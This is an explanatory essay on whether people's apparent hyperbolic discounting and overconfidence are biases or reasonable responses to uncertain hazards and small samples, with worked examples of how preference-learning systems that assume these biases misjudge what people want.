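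Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million, because they doubt that the stranger will come back. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, since a stranger who can still pay after a year is unlikely to fail the next day. Sozou's choice of prior gives an exact hyperbola, but other priors give other curves.

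Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that people who never change their plans merely because time has passed are less impatient about distant delays than about near ones if and only if the hazard falls over time. The risk that a promise will be broken plausibly falls in this way, but the risk of dying rises with age after childhood. Even so, people who start out unsure how frail they are may lower their estimate as they survive.

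### What happens on day 30

Sozou's result explains why a person might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow and also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. It does not explain why anyone would take the $100 on day 30 instead of waiting one more day for the $110. The promise has held for 30 days by then, so a high hazard is much less probable than it seemed at first.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive the update from Bayes' rule. With Sozou's prior, the hazard that the person expects after the promise has survived to time T is

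k / (1 + kT)

The person then discounts any further delay d with this smaller number in place of k, because

s(T + d) / s(T) = (1 + kT) / (1 + kT + kd) = 1 / (1 + d × k/(1 + kT))

With k = 1 per day, the expected hazard falls from 1 to 1/31 by day 30. The $110 due the next day is then worth 110 × 31/32 = $106.56 to the Bayesian who discounts for this hazard, so they wait. A hyperbolic discounter still uses k = 1 and takes the $100.

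| When and who | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, both people | $3.23 | $3.44 | $110 |
| Day 30, hyperbolic discounter | $100 | $55 | $100 |
| Day 30, hazard-wary Bayesian | $100 | $106.56 | $110 |

Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves that no hazard of this sort can make someone who maximises expected utility reverse their preferences. The theorem requires only that a reward today is certain and that the chance of receiving a later one falls steadily towards zero as the delay grows. Saito lists Sozou's theory among those that "cannot succeed" in explaining why people change their minds.

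Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, go further and argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal. They discuss a person who decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 instead of an eight-hour one on April 15. They argue that as April approaches and Congress has not repealed the tax laws, the person should expect a lower hazard and become even more determined not to postpone. The difference between the two values does grow, but their ratio does not. In the $100 and $110 example, the difference grows from 21 cents to $6.56, but the later sum is worth 1.066 times the earlier one on both days, so the Bayesian has no reason to switch in either direction.

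Much of the disagreement is about what "hyperbolic discounting" means. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that some researchers use the term for a difference in preferences between two pairs of offers, and others for a change of mind about one pair. Sozou explained only the difference between pairs. In one of Sozou's examples, someone prefers cake now to wine in a month, but wine in three months to cake in two. Participants in an online forum used this example to argue about the distinction. One called these preferences a rational response to uncertainty, and another replied that a rational person would not switch to the cake two months later.

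Both were right. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1.5 cakes and k is 1 per month. Wine in a month is worth 0.75 of a cake now, so the person takes the cake. But if the wine was promised in three months and the promise has held for two, the wine has a 3/4 chance of arriving and is worth 1.125 cakes, so the person should keep waiting. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, note that a trader could make money from people who predictably switch to the earlier reward, by first letting them choose the later one and then charging them to change their minds.

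The updating argument supports Evans and colleagues' reading of the walk to the donut shop. In the worked example, the naive agent gives in at the shop door. A hazard-wary agent there would value the cafe at 7.97 and the donut at 4.75, so it would keep walking. An unknown hazard also doesn't explain why Alice leaves her paper until the ninth day. If she had merely thought the assignment might be cancelled, with the same numbers she would have planned to write it on the second day and done so.

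### Do people expect promises to fail?

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for an adult to return with a second. Many people regard the waiting time as a measure of self-control. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested whether the waiting time also depends on how much the child trusts the adult.

*A New Interpretation of the Marshmallow Test* describes an experiment in which 28 children began an art project with used crayons, and a researcher promised to bring better supplies if they waited. The researcher kept this promise to only half the children. All of them then took the marshmallow test. According to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*, children who had met a reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and the others waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds.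 Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 others. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split in only about 1 experiment in 200.

A learner that fitted a discount curve to these children's waiting times would infer that those who had dealt with the unreliable adult were far more impatient, although the groups were meant to differ only in how the adult had behaved. But disappointment may have affected the children's mood as well as their trust. The experiment also can't show whether any child reversed a preference, because nobody asked the children in advance how long they meant to wait.

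Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, measured doubt directly. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between imaginary sums now and 1,000 yen after delays from one week to 25 years, and to say how sure they were that the delayed money would arrive. The students' confidence fell along a hyperbola as the delay grew, as Sozou's theory predicts, and those whose confidence fell faster also tended to discount more steeply.

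But doubt did not seem to be the whole explanation. Takahashi and colleagues also estimated how much each student devalued a reward for a given loss of confidence, and this did not correlate significantly with how steeply the student discounted. They conclude that doubt about payment does not account for the discounting, though the lack of a significant correlation among about 30 people is weak evidence. Luhmann and Bixter suggest that the task itself may have produced the match between doubt and discounting, because the students had just made their choices and were told to think back to them when judging the probabilities.

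Luhmann and Bixter asked 42 students about everyday hazards, such as whether an open seat in a college course would still be open in a week. When students didn't know how long an opportunity had already lasted, they gave it on average a 44% chance of lasting a further period. Their average estimate rose to 48%, 50% and 53% as the time it had already lasted increased. So people do seem to lower their estimate of a hazard, at least a little, when nothing has gone wrong. Someone who reasons this way about a promised payment can sensibly give hyperbolic answers on a single day without having any reason to break a plan later.

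### Following the same people

In most experiments on hyperbolic discounting, participants answer all the questions on one day. In one by Keren and Roelofsma, 82% of participants preferred 100 guilders now to 110 guilders in four weeks, but only 37% chose the 100 guilders when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, argue that such results cannot show inconsistent planning. In their example, the delayed payments are post-dated cheques. A person who is 85% sure that a cheque will clear should prefer $100 in cash to a cheque for $110, which is worth $93.50 to them. But if both payments are cheques with about the same risk, the person should take the larger one.

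Read and colleagues instead asked the same people twice. In their first experiment, 128 people chose between sums such as £22 and £23 a week apart, and chose again in later weeks as the dates approached. If people discount hyperbolically, most of those who change their minds should switch to the earlier payment. Of the 86 switches, 44 were towards the earlier payment and 42 towards the later one.

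In the second experiment, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and anyone who wanted the $20 certificate could get it within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the earlier certificate and 20 to the later one. Combining the experiments, Read and colleagues estimate that 50% of switches are impatient, with a 95% interval from 43% to 58%.

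Earlier studies had found large effects in opposite directions. Among patients in a substance abuse programme, Ainslie and Haendel counted 26 impatient switches and 4 patient ones. Sayman and Öncüler counted 29 impatient switches and 66 patient ones among MBA students. Read and colleagues suspect that talking with fellow participants encouraged the patients to take money for the weekend and the students to take the larger sum.

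People can also change their minds because they have learned something. One participant switched to the $20 certificate because she remembered her husband's birthday. In a study of pain relief during childbirth, many women who had planned to refuse anaesthesia asked for it once labour became painful. Other researchers cited this as an example of hyperbolic discounting, but nearly all the women who switched were first-time mothers, who may not have known how much it would hurt.

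Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that earlier work had often run together:

- stationarity: on any one day, a person's choice between two dated payments depends only on the amounts and the gap between the dates
- time invariance: the person gives the same answers on different days to questions about the same delays from the day of asking
- time consistency: the person ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever someone asks

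Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Researchers who assume time invariance can therefore treat a failure of stationarity as proof of inconsistency. But a Bayesian who accounts for an unknown hazard violates both stationarity and time invariance while remaining consistent.

To measure all three, Halevy asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia to choose between payments of $10 or $100 and slightly different payments a week later. They chose between now and next week, and between two dates a week apart about a month ahead. When that month had passed, they chose again. The experiment took place in weekly classes, so students didn't need an extra trip to collect a payment, and some saw classmates get paid before making their own choices. This reduced the risk that doubts about payment would affect the answers.

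More than half of the 176 students in the main analysis were time consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. Suppose a learner used questions asked on a single day to diagnose inconsistency in 100 people, half of them consistent. At these rates, it would misclassify about 12 consistent people as inconsistent and miss about 25 inconsistent ones. Halevy finds that the gap between stationarity and consistency remains substantial after allowing for doubts about payment and unexpected needs for cash.

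### Reversals that can make sense

Even an actual reversal need not be a mistake, because a person may face a fresh hazard with each new promise. If one stranger's promise has held for 30 days and a different stranger then offers $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the person has learned nothing about the new stranger. With k = 1, the new $110 is therefore worth only $55, less than the $100 available now. A record that lists only dates and amounts would show someone who planned to wait for $110 and then took $100. In the model used by Fedus and colleagues, the environment draws a new hazard at the start of each episode.

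The reversal makes sense only if the new hazard is a surprise. If the person knew at the start that waiting from day 30 to day 31 would expose them to a new unknown hazard, they should have planned to take the $100.

Another possibility, which Halevy developed in 2008, is that people value certainty highly and only the present is certain. Suppose every delayed payment has a 1% chance of disappearing each week. A payment of $110 in four weeks has a 96% chance of arriving and an expected value of about $106, but someone who strongly prefers a sure thing may still take $100 now. If the $100 is 26 weeks away and the $110 is 30 weeks away, their chances of arriving are 77% and 74%. Neither payment is certain, so the person chooses the $110. When week 26 comes, the $100 is certain, and the person switches to it.

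Keren and Roelofsma's experiment supports this explanation. When they gave every payment only a 50% chance of being real, the share of people choosing the immediate 100 guilders fell from 82% to 39%, close to the 33% who chose the earlier sum when both were far in the future. Hyperbolic discounting alone cannot explain the fall, because halving both chances leaves their ratio unchanged. Saito proved that when doubt about payment is the only reason for discounting, a person is biased towards the present if and only if they give extra weight to certainty. But many theorists consider this extra weight a mistake too, so a learner's designers would still have to decide whether to correct for it.

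Dasgupta and Maskin offer a better defence of reversals, in which the person or animal is unsure when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries provide 100 calories and will ripen by day 10, and the blackberries provide 120 and will ripen by day 20. The raspberries have a 40% chance of ripening early and the blackberries have an 80% chance, spread evenly over the days before each fruit's final date. Crows may eat the fruit first, with a constant hazard of 5% a day.

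At the start, the raspberries are worth 67.9 calories and the blackberries 69.5, so the blackbird watches the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened by day 9, the raspberries are worth 95.3 and the blackberries 85.1, and the blackbird does better by switching. At first it could expect to wait only 4 days longer for blackberries than for raspberries. By day 9 the expected extra wait is more than 6 days, because the early ripening that made the blackberries attractive has not happened. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that suit situations like this one. The same urges can lead to bad choices when the arrival dates are fixed.

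Waiting can also become less attractive because it has already gone on for a long time. Medical Xpress' *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013) reports research by the psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable, who argue that giving up can be rational when the timing of the reward is uncertain. Applying Sozou's mathematics to the arrival of a reward instead of its loss shows how this can happen. Suppose a child thinks that adults return at a constant but unknown rate, with an exponential prior of mean 1 per minute. The child initially gives the adult a 50% chance of returning within the next minute, but after nine minutes of waiting this has fallen to 9%. A child who begins to wait and then eats the marshmallow may have had enough willpower to continue, but come to expect a longer wait.

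If a promise could have failed but hasn't, the person should trust it more. But if a reward could have arrived and hasn't, the person may have reason to expect a longer wait. A learner given only the fact that someone waited and then quit cannot distinguish a lapse of self-control from this change in expectation, unless it is also given the person's beliefs about the arrival time.

### When the arithmetic is hard

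People's choices may also follow a hyperbolic curve because they find it hard to value delayed payments. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, tested this with choices that required similar arithmetic but involved no delay. For example, they asked people to value an immediate payment of $50 after it had been reduced by 4% twelve times in succession, which comes to $30.64. Because the payment is immediate, neither a person's patience nor the risk of a promised payment never arriving should affect the answer.

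The 500 participants in this part of the study nevertheless produced a hyperbolic pattern similar to the one for real delays. They undervalued payments that would shrink once or twice and overvalued those that would shrink many times. In the version without delays, Enke and colleagues estimated a present-bias factor of 0.85, where 1 means no present bias. Economists would normally take such a figure as strong evidence that people give extra weight to immediate rewards.

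Participants who made more mistakes in the version without delays also tended to have a more hyperbolic pattern in the version with delays, and the two kinds of choices had a correlation of 0.34. In a separate group of 645 people, those who gave inconsistent answers or doubted their own answers also had more hyperbolic patterns. Enke and colleagues attribute about 85% of the decline in impatience over longer delays to errors in valuing the payments. The main choices about delay were hypothetical because some payments were seven years away, but another group of 500 chose between real food-delivery vouchers.

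If this is right, people are making a mistake, but the built-in bias model misdescribes it. Someone who struggles with compound discounting may have no special weakness for immediate rewards. In that case, an assistant wouldn't help by protecting them from temptation, but presenting the sums more clearly might be enough.

Complexity did not explain one of Enke and colleagues' results. When they moved both payments further into the future by the same amount, people became more patient, as in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment. This effect was sizeable with real delays, absent in the version without them, and unrelated to how unsure people were of their answers. Enke and colleagues recommend this comparison for measuring present bias. But people can make all the choices in it on one day, so a fear that promised payments won't arrive could produce the same result.

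### Signs of a real mistake

Some impatient choices are hard to explain by an unknown hazard. Read and colleagues begin with the writer William Burroughs, who set out for Texas by car with a supply of heroin and a twelve-day schedule for reducing his dose, but had used it all four days later. He already had the drug, so he had no reason to worry that someone would fail to deliver it. At each dose he found a reason to take a little more than he had planned.

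Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment offers more systematic evidence. Workers chose a free snack a week in advance, then chose again just before receiving it. Across four groups of 50 people, 70 switched from fruit to junk food and 5 switched the other way. Both snacks would arrive at the same time, so the risk that the researchers wouldn't deliver gave nobody a reason to switch. Hunger at the second choice can't be the whole explanation either, because 23 people switched to junk food and 1 switched to fruit in the group that had eaten before both choices.

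Read and colleagues suggest that seeing or smelling food can trigger a desire for it even when time plays no direct part. They also warn that calling these switches hyperbolic discounting assumes that junk food brings its pleasure sooner and fruit brings larger benefits later. Someone who books a Thai restaurant and then eats at a Greek one has changed their mind too, but we wouldn't normally explain this by saying that Greek food gives more immediate pleasure. The assumption is reasonable for junk food, and a learner that treated the workers' last-minute choices as their considered preferences could easily be wrong.

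Wanting to commit in advance is a stronger sign of a real problem. A hazard-wary Bayesian expects to agree with their present plan later, so they gain nothing by removing options. A person who expects to give in to temptation may give something up to remove them. Dasgupta and Maskin cite people who save for Christmas in accounts that make early withdrawal difficult, and pigeons that learn to commit themselves to waiting for a larger reward. The sophisticated agent's detour around the donut shop is another example, because a hazard-wary agent would expect to walk past the donuts and would have no reason to take the longer path.

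Demand for commitment is a limited test of self-control problems. A naive person doesn't foresee the temptation and so won't ask for protection from it. In his 2005 paper, Halevy cites an experiment that found little demand for commitment, and Enke and colleagues cite work in which people appeared to want commitment because they were confused about the choice. A learner should therefore treat restrictions that a person pays for as good evidence of a self-control problem, especially when the person understands the terms, but should not treat the absence of such restrictions as evidence that there is no problem.

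### What a learner without a hazard infers

Suppose a person correctly believes that an acquaintance breaks one promise in five. The acquaintance offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The later payment has an expected value of 0.8 × $110 = $88, so the person takes the $100.

A learner with hyperbolic discounting built in, and no hazard in its behavioural model, must explain this choice by impatience. If the choice was not a random slip, the person valued the later payment at less than $100, so

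110 / (1 + k) < 100

and k must be above 0.1 per day. An assistant that corrects for the supposed impatience will wait for the $110 on the person's behalf. It collects $88 on average and gives up $100, an expected loss of $12. Over five such offers, the person would receive about $440 instead of $500.

Repeated choices of the $100 only raise the probability the learner assigns to k being above 0.1, because its model includes no other systematic explanation. The error can also distort the learner's estimate of what the person wants. If it settles on k = 0.25, at which the delayed $110 is worth $88, it will divide the value of any reward ten days away by 3.5. Suppose the person then spends an hour applying to a reliable employer who will reply in ten days. The learner will infer that a reply is worth at least three and a half hours of effort to them, though it may be worth barely more than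 one.

The assistant's mistake would be different if the person were wrong about the acquaintance's reliability. If only one promise in 100 fails, the $110 is worth $108.90 on average, so waiting gains $8.90. The assistant could then correct the person's false belief by showing them the acquaintance's record. An impatient person who already knew the record would still take the $100.

Adding a hazard to the model is not enough to tell these people apart. If h is the chance that the person thinks the promise will fail, the choice shows only that

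(1 − h) / (1 + k) < 100/110

A perfectly patient person would choose this way if h were above 9.1%, and a perfectly trusting person would do so if k were above 0.1. Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for inferring a discount function's parameters from a series of decisions and tested it on simulated problems. The hazard in their model can fall over time, so the model can represent someone who becomes more patient the longer a promise has held. But even an accurate discount function doesn't show whether the person is impatient or expects promises to fail.

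To tell impatience from doubt about the promise, the learner needs choices in which the promise's reliability changes but the delay stays the same. If a bank guarantees the $110 and the person now waits until tomorrow, impatience was a poor explanation for their earlier choice. If they still take the $100, doubt about the acquaintance was a poor explanation, but they aren't necessarily impatient, since they may need the money today.

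## Overconfidence or a small sample

Someone who takes a risk may not mind the danger much, or may think it is smaller than it is. Some designers of preference learners have built in the assumption that people underrate danger, because psychologists have reported overconfidence in hundreds of studies. But a person who has seen few accidents can underrate a danger without reasoning badly. Sensible people who know little about their own abilities would also be expected to produce several of the well-known findings about overconfidence.

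### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that researchers have used the word for three different errors:

- overestimation: thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three
- overplacement: thinking you rank higher among other people than you do
- overprecision: being too sure that a belief is accurate, such as giving ranges that you are 90% sure of but that contain the truth only half the time

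About 64% of the empirical studies they found measured overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. Many asked people questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure they were of each answer. This method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because people who are too sure of an answer also overestimate their chance of being right.

Moore and Healy measured the three errors separately. They gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. The participants estimated the probability of every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more money for accurate estimates. The last column below shows by how many points they overestimated their lead over the other person.

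| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

On easy quizzes, participants underestimated their scores but overrated their rank, and on hard quizzes they did the opposite. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges that participants were 90.5% sure of contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

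### How designers build it in

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate people who plan with distorted probabilities. If an action leads to situation s′ with probability P(s′), the person plans as if the probability were

P(s′)ⁿ / (the sum of P(s″)ⁿ over every situation s″ that could follow)

At n = 1 the person's beliefs are accurate. As n grows, the most likely outcome seems closer and closer to certain, and at n = 0 every possible outcome seems equally likely. Chan and colleagues call this distortion the "illusion of control". In one of their test worlds, a step across ice goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. If both sides are equally likely, a person with n = 2 expects to go in the intended direction 0.64/0.66 ≈ 97% of the time.

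A learner that builds in this distortion can draw different conclusions from a risky choice. Suppose a person takes a shortcut that saves them $1 worth of time and carries a 10% chance of a fall. If they know the risk, they must mind a fall less than losing $10. If they distort it with n = 2, they put it at 0.01/0.82 = 1.2%, so they could mind a fall as much as losing $82.

Other designers have used similar distortions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulate a person who underestimates the chance that a move will go wrong and so heads for a distant goal instead of a nearer one that is safe to reach. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulate a person who overestimates the probability of the most likely next state and takes the shortest path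 past an area of heavy losses.

Raising probabilities to a power makes a person too sure of the most likely outcome, good or bad, so the formula comes closest to overprecision. It doesn't represent rank or optimism. A person with n = 2 and a 10% chance of winning a prize, for example, would estimate that chance at 1.2%. Chan and colleagues use a separate formula for optimism, which makes better outcomes seem more likely.

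For estimates of success, setting n > 1 can even shift predictions in the wrong direction. If we treat the average quiz score as the chance of getting a question right, Moore and Healy's participants estimated their chance at 86.4% on easy quizzes, when it was 88.6%, and at 15% on hard ones, when it was 7.1%. The formula reproduces these estimates only with n at about 0.9 and 0.7, which would count as underconfidence. A learner with n = 2 would model people as estimating a 98% chance on an easy quiz.

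### Noisy judgements and trick questions

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994 that when people judge their own performance with some error, their estimates regress towards the middle. Moore and Healy build on this with a Bayesian account of both estimates and rankings.

An example with made-up numbers shows how it works. A student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and expects other students to do the same. The difficulty of the quiz is uncertain, with a variance of 3, and each student's own luck and skill add a variance of 1. After the quiz the student has a rough impression of how it went, and the error in that impression also has a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then gives

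estimate of own score = 1/5 × 5 + 4/5 × impression

The weight of 1/5 on the prior expectation is the variance of the error divided by the total variance of 5. If the quiz was easy and everyone scored 9, the student's impression will be 9 on average, and their estimate of their own score will be 8.2. The impression is a poorer guide to another student's score, because it also reflects the first student's own luck and skill, so the weight on the prior expectation rises to 2/5 and the estimate is 7.4. The student underestimates their own score but believes they did better than the other student. If the quiz was hard and everyone scored 1, the estimates are 1.8 for the student's own score and 2.6 for the other student's, so the student overestimates their own score but believes they did worse.

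The people in this example are not flattering themselves. Moore and Healy's predictions require only that people's estimates fall between what they expected and what they observed, not that people are perfect Bayesians. The account also explains why people sometimes seem far too modest. In one study they cite, participants gave themselves an average chance of 6% of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

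It can explain why smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer while believing that they are at less risk than other smokers. A learner built to assume that people are overconfident about their health would take smokers to underrate the danger, so it would tend to infer from their smoking that they fear cancer more than they do.

Quiz writers can also make people look overconfident by choosing unusual questions. Suppose a person has to say which of two cities is larger, and relies on the rule that a country's capital is usually its biggest city. The rule works well in most countries, so the person is right to trust it. But a quiz writer who wants interesting questions may pick Canberra and Sydney, Ankara and Istanbul, or Brasília and São Paulo, and the person will confidently get all of them wrong. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers should instead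 draw questions at random from a class of things people know, and overconfidence falls when they do.

Moore and Healy offer other reasons for the fall. A random draw includes some very easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate themselves, and people can judge their answers better on a familiar subject. Either way, designers should not estimate a person's overconfidence from trick questions and then apply it to everyday choices. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to regression and similar statistical effects, and that a selective focus on certain data has sustained the idea of a general overconfidence bias.

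Regression is also part of the dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning reported that the lowest scorers on a test overrate themselves the most, and argued that these people lack the skill to judge their own answers. But regression alone would lead low scorers to guess too high and high scorers too low, even if both had equal insight into their performance. Burson, Larrick and Klayman later found that on hard tasks the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst. Low scorers may still have a less reliable impression of how they did, but a learner should not infer from low skill alone that someone is unusually bad at judging their own performance.

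### Small samples taken at face value

People may be overprecise because they remember only a few examples and treat them as typical. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, describe someone who estimates the population of Burma from the populations of a few other Asian countries they recall.

Suppose the person recalls the populations of three countries and is asked for a range that is certain to contain Burma's. They give the range from the smallest of the three to the largest. If Burma is a typical Asian country, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in population among the four. It falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, so a range the person calls certain is right only half the time. Hansson and colleagues found the same figure in a simulation with the populations of 188 countries.

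Less extreme ranges also contain too few values, for similar reasons. With four remembered examples, a range that should contain half of all values contains 39% on average even if its centre is correct, because small samples tend to show too little spread. The centre is usually somewhat off too, which reduces the figure to 34%.

The same person can be well calibrated when someone else supplies the range and asks how likely it is to contain Burma's population. The person can recall three countries and answer with the share whose populations fall inside the range. This share is right on average, even though any one answer may be far off. Hansson and colleagues therefore predicted that people would be much more overconfident when they produce ranges than when they judge them.

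To test this, they asked 20 students to give ranges for the populations of various countries, and another 20 to give the probability that each range was correct. The results confirmed the prediction. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) develops the idea and concludes that people accurately describe the examples they have, but uncritically treat them as a guide to everything else.

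This matters for a learner that measures overconfidence before correcting for it. The same person, drawing on the same memories, may appear badly overconfident when asked for the dates between which they are certain to finish a job, but realistic when asked how likely they are to finish between those dates.

### Most drivers can rightly rank themselves above average

In a well-known study by Svenson, 77% of Swedish participants rated themselves as safer drivers than the median (discussed in Benoît and Dubra, *Overconfidence?*, 2007). Only half of any group can be above its median, so many psychologists concluded that people have an inflated view of themselves. Benoît and Dubra reply in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), the published version of their argument, that such figures alone cannot show that anyone is overconfident, because drivers don't know exactly how safe they are.

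Suppose half of all drivers have a 10% chance of an accident each year and the other half have a 50% chance. New drivers know this but not which half they belong to. After one year, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them should give the following probability to being in the better half:

0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64

So 70% of drivers rightly think they are probably better than the median. The other 30% have had an accident and should put their probability of being better than the median at 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. The average probability over all drivers is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.17 = 0.5, which equals the share of drivers in the better half.

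Benoît and Dubra give a more striking example, in which equal numbers of drivers have an 80%, 40% and zero chance of an accident. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident, and each of them puts the probability of being in the top third at 5/9.

A learner that mistakes such beliefs for overconfidence can give bad advice. In the example with two kinds of driver, someone who hasn't had an accident should put the chance of having one in the next year at 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 24%. If an accident costs $1,000 and insurance costs $270, this driver is right to decline the insurance, ignoring risk aversion. A learner that uses the average accident rate of 30% would value the insurance at $300 and classify the refusal as a mistake. An assistant that bought the policy on the driver's behalf would cost them about $27 a year on average.

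Rankings are also hard to interpret because a single answer has to summarise a range of possibilities. Benoît and Dubra describe a woman who is unsure of her reaction time. She could reasonably give any of three answers. Counting from the slowest, her average estimate would put her in the sixth tenth of the population, her median estimate in the seventh, and her most likely time in the eighth.

To detect real overplacement, researchers have to ask people how strongly they believe that they are above the median. In a rational population, these beliefs average 50%. If 70% of drivers were each 80% sure of being in the better half, the average would be at least 56%, which is too high. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, ran two experiments using this stricter kind of test. On easy quizzes, they found overplacement that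 rational updating could not explain, as long as participants understood what kind of quiz they were taking.

### What remains of overconfidence

Some people do overrate themselves even when they have plenty of evidence. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites research in which truck drivers persistently overestimated how many miles they drove each week. A small sample is a poor explanation for this, because the drivers could compare their estimates with the true figure every week. The paper also cites evidence that chief executives of large American companies overestimate their ability to raise the share price, and keep their stock options for too long as a result.

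Overprecision has survived the criticism best. Moore and Healy's Bayesian account predicts both overestimation and underestimation, but it cannot explain why people's ranges are too narrow for every type of quiz. They found this for 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% ranges as well as 90% ranges. Other researchers have reduced overprecision by changing the question, but Moore and Healy report that this did not produce underprecision.

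How overprecise people are depends on how much they know. Before taking a quiz, when participants could only guess at the scores, their 90% ranges contained the true score 55% of the time. After the quiz, this rose to 86%. Participants were also partly aware of how much they knew, since those who gave wider ranges for their own score tended to make larger errors.

This is a problem for a learner that uses a single value of n. Raising a bell curve to the power n and rescaling it divides its variance by n. If the participants' errors follow a bell curve, a hit rate of 55% corresponds to an n of about 4.7, and a hit rate of 86% to about 1.3. The learner would need very different corrections for the same people, asked about the same quizzes, before and after they had learned something.

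### How much a small sample excuses

Suppose an activity carries a 5% risk of an accident each time. The chance of having no accidents in ten tries is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most people who try it ten times will have none. If they estimate the risk only from how often they have had an accident, they will put it at zero.

A Bayesian who starts out thinking that every level of risk is equally likely would estimate it at

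(accidents + 1) / (trials + 2) = 1/12 = 8.3%

This estimate is also wrong, but it is reasonable, because nobody could work out from ten trials that the risk is 5%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the Bayesian's estimate would fall to about 0.1%. A person who relied on the raw frequency would say zero after ten trials and still say zero after 1,000, and having only a small sample does not excuse ignoring its size.

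The difference affects people's decisions. Suppose an accident costs $100 and a $4 precaution prevents it. At the true risk, the precaution saves $5 on average, so it is worth taking. The Bayesian expects it to save $8.33 and takes it. The person who puts the risk at zero refuses it and ends up $1 worse off on average each time.

Someone who thinks an accident is impossible would refuse the precaution however bad an accident would be, so a learner can't tell from the refusal how much they want to avoid one. A learner that assumes this person knows the true risk will nonetheless infer that an accident is less bad to them than losing $80. It should instead keep its earlier estimate of how bad an accident is to them until they face a risk they believe in.

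People may still have a good reason to consider very few possibilities when thinking takes time. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2014) considered a mind that decides by sampling from its own beliefs, a little like imagining possible outcomes one at a time. They found that if each sample takes enough time, people can earn the most over the long run by making many quick decisions from very few samples, often just one.

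For example, suppose you have enough information to be 70% sure that the left of two boxes contains a prize, but can use it only by imagining where the prize might be. If you imagine one outcome and follow it, you will find the prize 58% of the time. If you imagine three and go with the majority, you will find it 61% of the time. If opening a box takes 10 seconds and imagining each outcome takes 2, you will find 2.9 prizes a minute by imagining one outcome and 2.3 by imagining three. But if imagining an outcome takes only a tenth of a second, you will do slightly better with three.

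This argument is a better case for deciding quickly than for being confident. You can open a box after imagining one outcome and still know that you may well be wrong. The argument also applies best to small decisions that come up often. Before a risky operation, spending a few more minutes on thought is a small loss compared with making a mistake.

### Carrying the correction too far

The case for correcting overconfidence is weakest when the learner measures it in one situation and applies it in another. Suppose 10% of rides on a rough track end in a fall that does $100 of damage to the bicycle. Nora has ridden it ten times without falling, which would happen to 35% of riders who tried. Similar tracks have been very safe, so she puts the risk at about 1% and turns down a $5 shuttle that would take her around the track.

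A learner that starts with Nora's true preferences can calculate that the $5 shuttle would have saved her $10 on average. It infers that she is overconfident and estimates n = 2, which turns a 10% risk into 1.2%. This estimate describes her present belief well.

Two years later Nora has ridden the track 300 times and fallen 30 times, so she knows the risk. The shuttle is now free, but she still rides because she enjoys the view. She expects to lose $10 in damage, so the view must be worth at least that much to her. The learner still uses n = 2, so it infers only that the view is worth at least $1.22. If its best guess is $5, an assistant will put her on the shuttle and take away something she knowingly chose.

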